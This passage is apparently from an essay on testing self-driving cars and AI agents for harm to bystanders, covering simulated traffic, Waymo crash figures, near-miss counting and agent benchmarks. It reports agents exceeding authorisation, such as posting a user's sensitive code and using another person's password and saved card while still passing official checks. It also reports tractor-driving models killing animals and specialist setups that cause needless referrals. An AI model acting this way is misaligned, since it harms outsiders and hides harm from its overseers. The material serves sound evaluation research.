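In the same experiment, an average of 0.98 other vehicles per scene caused a collision with the car when traffic was replayed, compared with 0.14 when the best learned drivers controlled it. The car followed the same path both times, so the whole improvement came from the other drivers. A planner that chose these paths would look about seven times safer by this measure in reactive traffic, without being any better at avoiding people.

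Simulated drivers can be even more helpful if one model controls both them and the tested car, because the model moving them also plans what the car will do next. Zhang and colleagues compare this setting with their own, and in it the same three leading models had only about 0.01 such collisions per scene. A test of dependence should hide the car's plans from the simulated people.

Testing a planner in both reactive and non-reactive traffic is better than choosing one. A planner that does well in both probably doesn't depend much on other drivers' reactions. One that does well only in reactive traffic needs further testing, and testers can make the simulated drivers react later to see how much delay the planner can tolerate.

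This would be a useful check on the planner that Distelzweig and colleagues built. It can edge towards another lane to encourage the driver there to yield, but they acknowledge that it may become unsafe if people don't behave as it assumes. The planner compares each driver's movements with two forecasts, one in which she responds to the car and one that leaves out such responses. It then relies more on whichever fits better:

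new confidence = *c* × *L*₁ / (*c* × *L*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *L*₂)

Here *c* is the planner's previous confidence that she is responding, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ measure how well the two forecasts fit her latest movement. If confidence starts at 50% and the forecast without a response fits four times as well each time, it drops to 20% after one observation and 6% after two. But the two forecasts may look almost the same until she would have had to brake. A test with a late driver would show whether the planner's confidence drops in time.

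### Collisions that are somebody else's fault

To avoid penalizing the tested agent unfairly, benchmarks count only the collisions that are its fault. nuPlan, for example, counts a collision against the planner if it drives into a stopped car, but generally not if another car hits it from behind. This is sensible when the planner's car has been waiting at a red light for ten seconds and a replayed driver hits it.

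But the same rule can excuse a car that pulls out just in front of a driver who isn't paying attention. If she hits it from behind, she gets the blame, even though the car's plan worked only if she braked. Fault scoring can therefore exclude the collisions that show an agent depends on other people. It also makes little sense for someone who can't be at fault, such as a two-year-old in the road.

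Testers could report every collision, then rerun the scene from a few seconds earlier to see whether the agent could have prevented it by braking sooner, waiting or leaving more room. They would usually still clear the car at the red light, because nothing it could reasonably do would help, but they would blame the car that pulled out.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. An earlier Waymo study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

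This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars reduce total harm, which is the most important thing for a city to know about them. The cars drove these miles on real streets, among whatever children, blind people and drunk people happened to be there.

The 82% fall in harm is weaker evidence about how Waymo achieved it, because either part of the harm-rate formula, *e* × (1 − *a*), could have changed. Here *e* is the rate of dangerous encounters and *a* is the share in which people avoid harm. If people avoid harm equally well around both kinds of car, Waymo creates 82% fewer dangerous encounters. If they avoid harm 99% of the time around human drivers and 99.82% of the time around Waymo's conspicuous white cars, both create dangerous encounters equally often.

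There are good reasons to doubt the second explanation. People who step in front of Waymo's cars as a prank are taking less care than usual. Many injury crashes also involve other vehicles, whose drivers have no obvious reason to be five times better at avoiding a Waymo than another car.

A 2021 study by Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo gives more direct evidence. They reconstructed fatal crashes from the company's service area in Arizona and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. It avoided the collision or made it less severe in all 20 simulations that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The test is relevant because every original crash had killed someone, so the simulations included many people who had not managed to get out of the way. But 20 simulations by the company that makes the car can't establish a failure rate.

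The 82% figure also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people, 10 of whom had no chance of avoiding the car. An 82% reduction leaves 18 injuries. If those 18 include all 10 of the people who couldn't react, their risk hasn't changed, while injuries among everyone else have fallen from 90 to 8. If they include only two of those 10, injuries have fallen by about 80% in both groups. Police reports rarely record whether a pedestrian could have moved faster, so crash counts alone can't distinguish these cases.

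### Near-misses and who prevented them

Near-misses are much more common than crashes, and they can show who did the avoiding. In the Swedish traffic conflict technique, which researchers at Lund University developed, trained observers watch a junction and record each time someone brakes or swerves to prevent a collision. They estimate how much time was left when the evasive action began:

time to accident = distance to the collision point / speed

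If a pedestrian jumps back when a car is 12 metres away and travelling at 8 metres per second, the time to accident is 1.5 seconds. A shorter time or a higher speed makes the conflict more serious.

For a driverless car or a delivery robot, the operator could also record whether the machine, the person, or both acted to avoid a collision. A company might then report that its robots had 40 near-misses per 10,000 encounters and that the pedestrian did all the avoiding in 30 of them. A rival whose robots had 60 near-misses per 10,000 encounters, but resolved 55 of them alone, would have a worse total but depend far less on pedestrians.

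A count of near-misses leaves out less visible help, such as when someone waits at the kerb because she doesn't trust the car. It also includes people who jumped when they didn't need to, which Waymo says happened on Sanchez Street.

A simulated replay can help with the second problem. Engineers take the car's recording, remove the person's jump out of the way, and let her keep moving as she was before. They run the car's software live so that it can respond to the new situation. If the simulated car stops in time, her jump was unnecessary; otherwise, it saved her.

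Waymo has already applied this method to its test drivers. In a 2020 study of 6.1 million miles in Arizona, Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts between Waymo's cars and other road users or objects. Eighteen happened on the road, and 29 happened in simulations of what would have followed if the test driver had not taken over. The road record alone therefore left out more than 60% of the contacts, because test drivers had prevented them. A similar test for pedestrians would remove the bystander's action instead of the driver's.

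The result depends on what the engineers assume the bystander would have done. She might have kept walking, stopped or fallen. A regulator could require tests of all three, which would prevent a company from choosing the most convenient one.

### What software-agent benchmarks count

Benchmarks for software agents have recently begun to test whether an agent respects people's interests, but most cover only the user's. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 286 tasks that each specify the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and certain actions the user did not authorise. In one, a user asks an agent to consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account.

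Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't, though this doesn't prove that consulting the user caused the difference. Bystanders benefit when agents stay within their instructions, since an agent that oversteps can easily delete somebody else's files. But harm to outsiders is only a label on some tasks and doesn't affect the score, so an agent that harms an outsider while doing exactly what its user asked would pass.

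Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, test agents that deal with another party on someone's behalf. An agent selling a used car fails if it reveals the seller's minimum price or gives in to a pushy buyer. "Harm" in this benchmark means harm to the seller. Outsiders count mainly in the confidentiality tasks, where an agent might reveal the names of witnesses. *Loyal Agents* (2026) also tests whether agents protect their principals, using 10,298 samples that cover bargaining, financial advice and similar tasks.

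Tests of loyalty are worthwhile because people need to trust an agent that negotiates for them, but they can't show whether the agent is safe for everyone else. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that current agents lack any explicit model of who might be affected by their actions and what they owe each of those people. A benchmark that scores only loyalty gives developers little reason to add such a model.

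In other benchmarks, the agent has to consider outsiders when making a decision. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) contains 2,400 cases built from sources such as aviation accident reports. A model must decide whether to comply with a request, refuse it or refer it to someone senior, and hidden harm to others is one of the considerations. Eight models, mostly older ones, chose correctly 59% of the time on average. Assigning policy, hidden harm and oversight to three separate specialist agents raised unnecessary referrals from 4% to 28%, so looking harder for harm can also cause a lot of needless caution. However, the models only choose an answer, and the benchmark doesn't simulate how that choice affects anyone.

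*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) separates results by who would be hurt. Assistants received first-person video, as if from smart glasses, along with a harmful request. One model, Gemma 4 E4B, gave an unsafe response 54% of the time overall. The rate was 63% when the user was the likely victim, 51% for another person in view and 48% for a specific person elsewhere. The model was therefore somewhat safer for bystanders than for users, a difference the overall rate doesn't show. But the test covers harmful requests, whereas many bystanders need protection from an agent carrying out an ordinary request.

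### Measuring what happens to the other person

A more direct method is to check the affected person's account after the agent has finished. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, did this with agents that store several users' passwords in a shared memory. They split the chance of harm into three parts:

chance of harm = chance that the agent sees another person's password × chance that it then uses it × chance that this changes her account

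When agents searched the shared memory normally, they often saw other people's passwords but rarely used them. As a stress test, the researchers then replaced the user's password for one app with somebody else's and presented it as the user's. Each of seven agents used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15.

The benchmark's official check missed some of this. Across the experiments, 29 runs passed it while using another person's account. In 19 of the 28 runs with detailed logs, the agent had changed that account. One agent used the other person's saved card to buy the earbuds its user wanted, and it passed all nine tests. Zhao and colleagues likewise had to look beyond the user's request to find the harm in their wrong-record experiment.

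Naming the owner in the stored note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. This is convincing because the runs in each pair used the same task and password and differed only in the note's wording. The audit still undercounts harm, since it detects changes but misses an agent that only reads someone's email.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) measures harm to victims that can't complain. Language models direct tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it with no penalty or go around it, usually using 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Rocks serve as a control, because hitting one damages the tractor. Every model avoided almost all the rocks, so confusion about how to steer doesn't explain the animal deaths.

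The models' behavior depended heavily on their instructions. When told that the crew's morality would count towards its score, five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that line, all six killed more than 84%. When four bullet points about how the tractor works were added to the instructions that mentioned morality, one model's rate rose from 3% to 18% and another's from 4% to 39%. Results for animals may not carry over to people, whom models are trained much more to protect. But the experiment shows that developers need to test an agent with the same instructions it will have in use.

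An agent can also do harm by leaving everyone else worse off. *CEO Arena* (2026) has eight agents run competing companies, then replaces one of them with a simple rule-based program and compares the results. One model earned about $132,000 more than the program on average, but the market's total result was about $90,000 worse. The comparison used only three runs, and beating a rival isn't wrong. Still, swapping the agent for a plain alternative is a good way to find harm to others that its own results don't show.

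### A paired test with a silent person

In the password and tractor experiments, the victim never objects. A paired test would add versions in which she does, to show how much an agent's good record depends on her objecting.

Suppose a housing association asks its agent to withdraw parking permits that nobody has used for three months and offer them to people on the waiting list. One of these permits belongs to Ruth, who is in hospital and will need her car when she comes home. Her file records this, and the agent can open it. The test has four versions.

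| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Ruth objects before anyone else gets the permit |
| Late | Ruth objects a week after someone else has got it |
| Silent | Ruth never responds |
| Control | The permit belongs to someone who has moved away |

At the end, the simulator checks whether Ruth still has her permit, regardless of what the agent reports, and whether the agent told anyone on the waiting list about her hospital stay. The control detects an agent that protects Ruth by never withdrawing permits.

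If Ruth can object only after the agent has acted, the agent behaves the same way with all three versions of Ruth, so testers can run it once and work out all three results. An agent that withdraws permits without opening the files would look safe in the version where Ruth objects promptly and fail in the other two, entirely because of how Ruth reacts.

If the agent writes to her first, testers need separate runs to see what it does when she doesn't answer. It might check her file, ask the housing association, or treat her silence as agreement, as Michigan's fraud system in effect did.

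Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, show how to build such versions at scale. They turned 618 tasks into 3,678 simulated worlds. Worlds built from the same task share an instruction and a correct result, and differ only in planted problems, such as a message from someone with no authority over the task. The average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the problems were present. They also confirm that an agent that does nothing doesn't pass by accident, a check worth copying. Their scoring flags irreversible effects outside the task, but it treats them as losses to the user, so a test for bystanders would need to score Ruth's result separately.

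### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent completes every silent trial without harming anyone. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With no failures in only 300 trials, that limit rises to about 1 in 100. To support the limit of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 4,700 trials if there is one failure and 6,300 if there are two.

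The calculation applies to each group separately. If only 60 of a test's 3,000 trials involve a person who never reacts, the test can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 5% for that group.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 100 situations 30 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the tester has learned about only 100 cases. Brazilek and colleagues therefore count each tractor shift as one observation, however many animals the model met during it.

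Detecting a gap in failure rates between the two versions takes fewer runs than measuring its size. In a paired test, the informative pairs are those where the agent fails in one version and succeeds in the other. If reactions made no difference, the failure would be equally likely to occur in either version, and the chance that six such pairs all had the failure in the silent version would be about 1 in 64. If the true gap were 1.5 percentage points and the agent never failed only in the version with reactions, 400 pairs would produce about six informative pairs on average. Some tests of that size would produce fewer, so a careful tester would plan for more than 400 pairs.

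Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. An agent whose decisions affect 200 silent people a day could stay within that limit and still harm one of them every five days. For very rare failures, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Cruise would have needed about 300 million miles of ordinary driving without a collision like the one it had in San Francisco to show that such collisions would happen less than once in 100 million miles.
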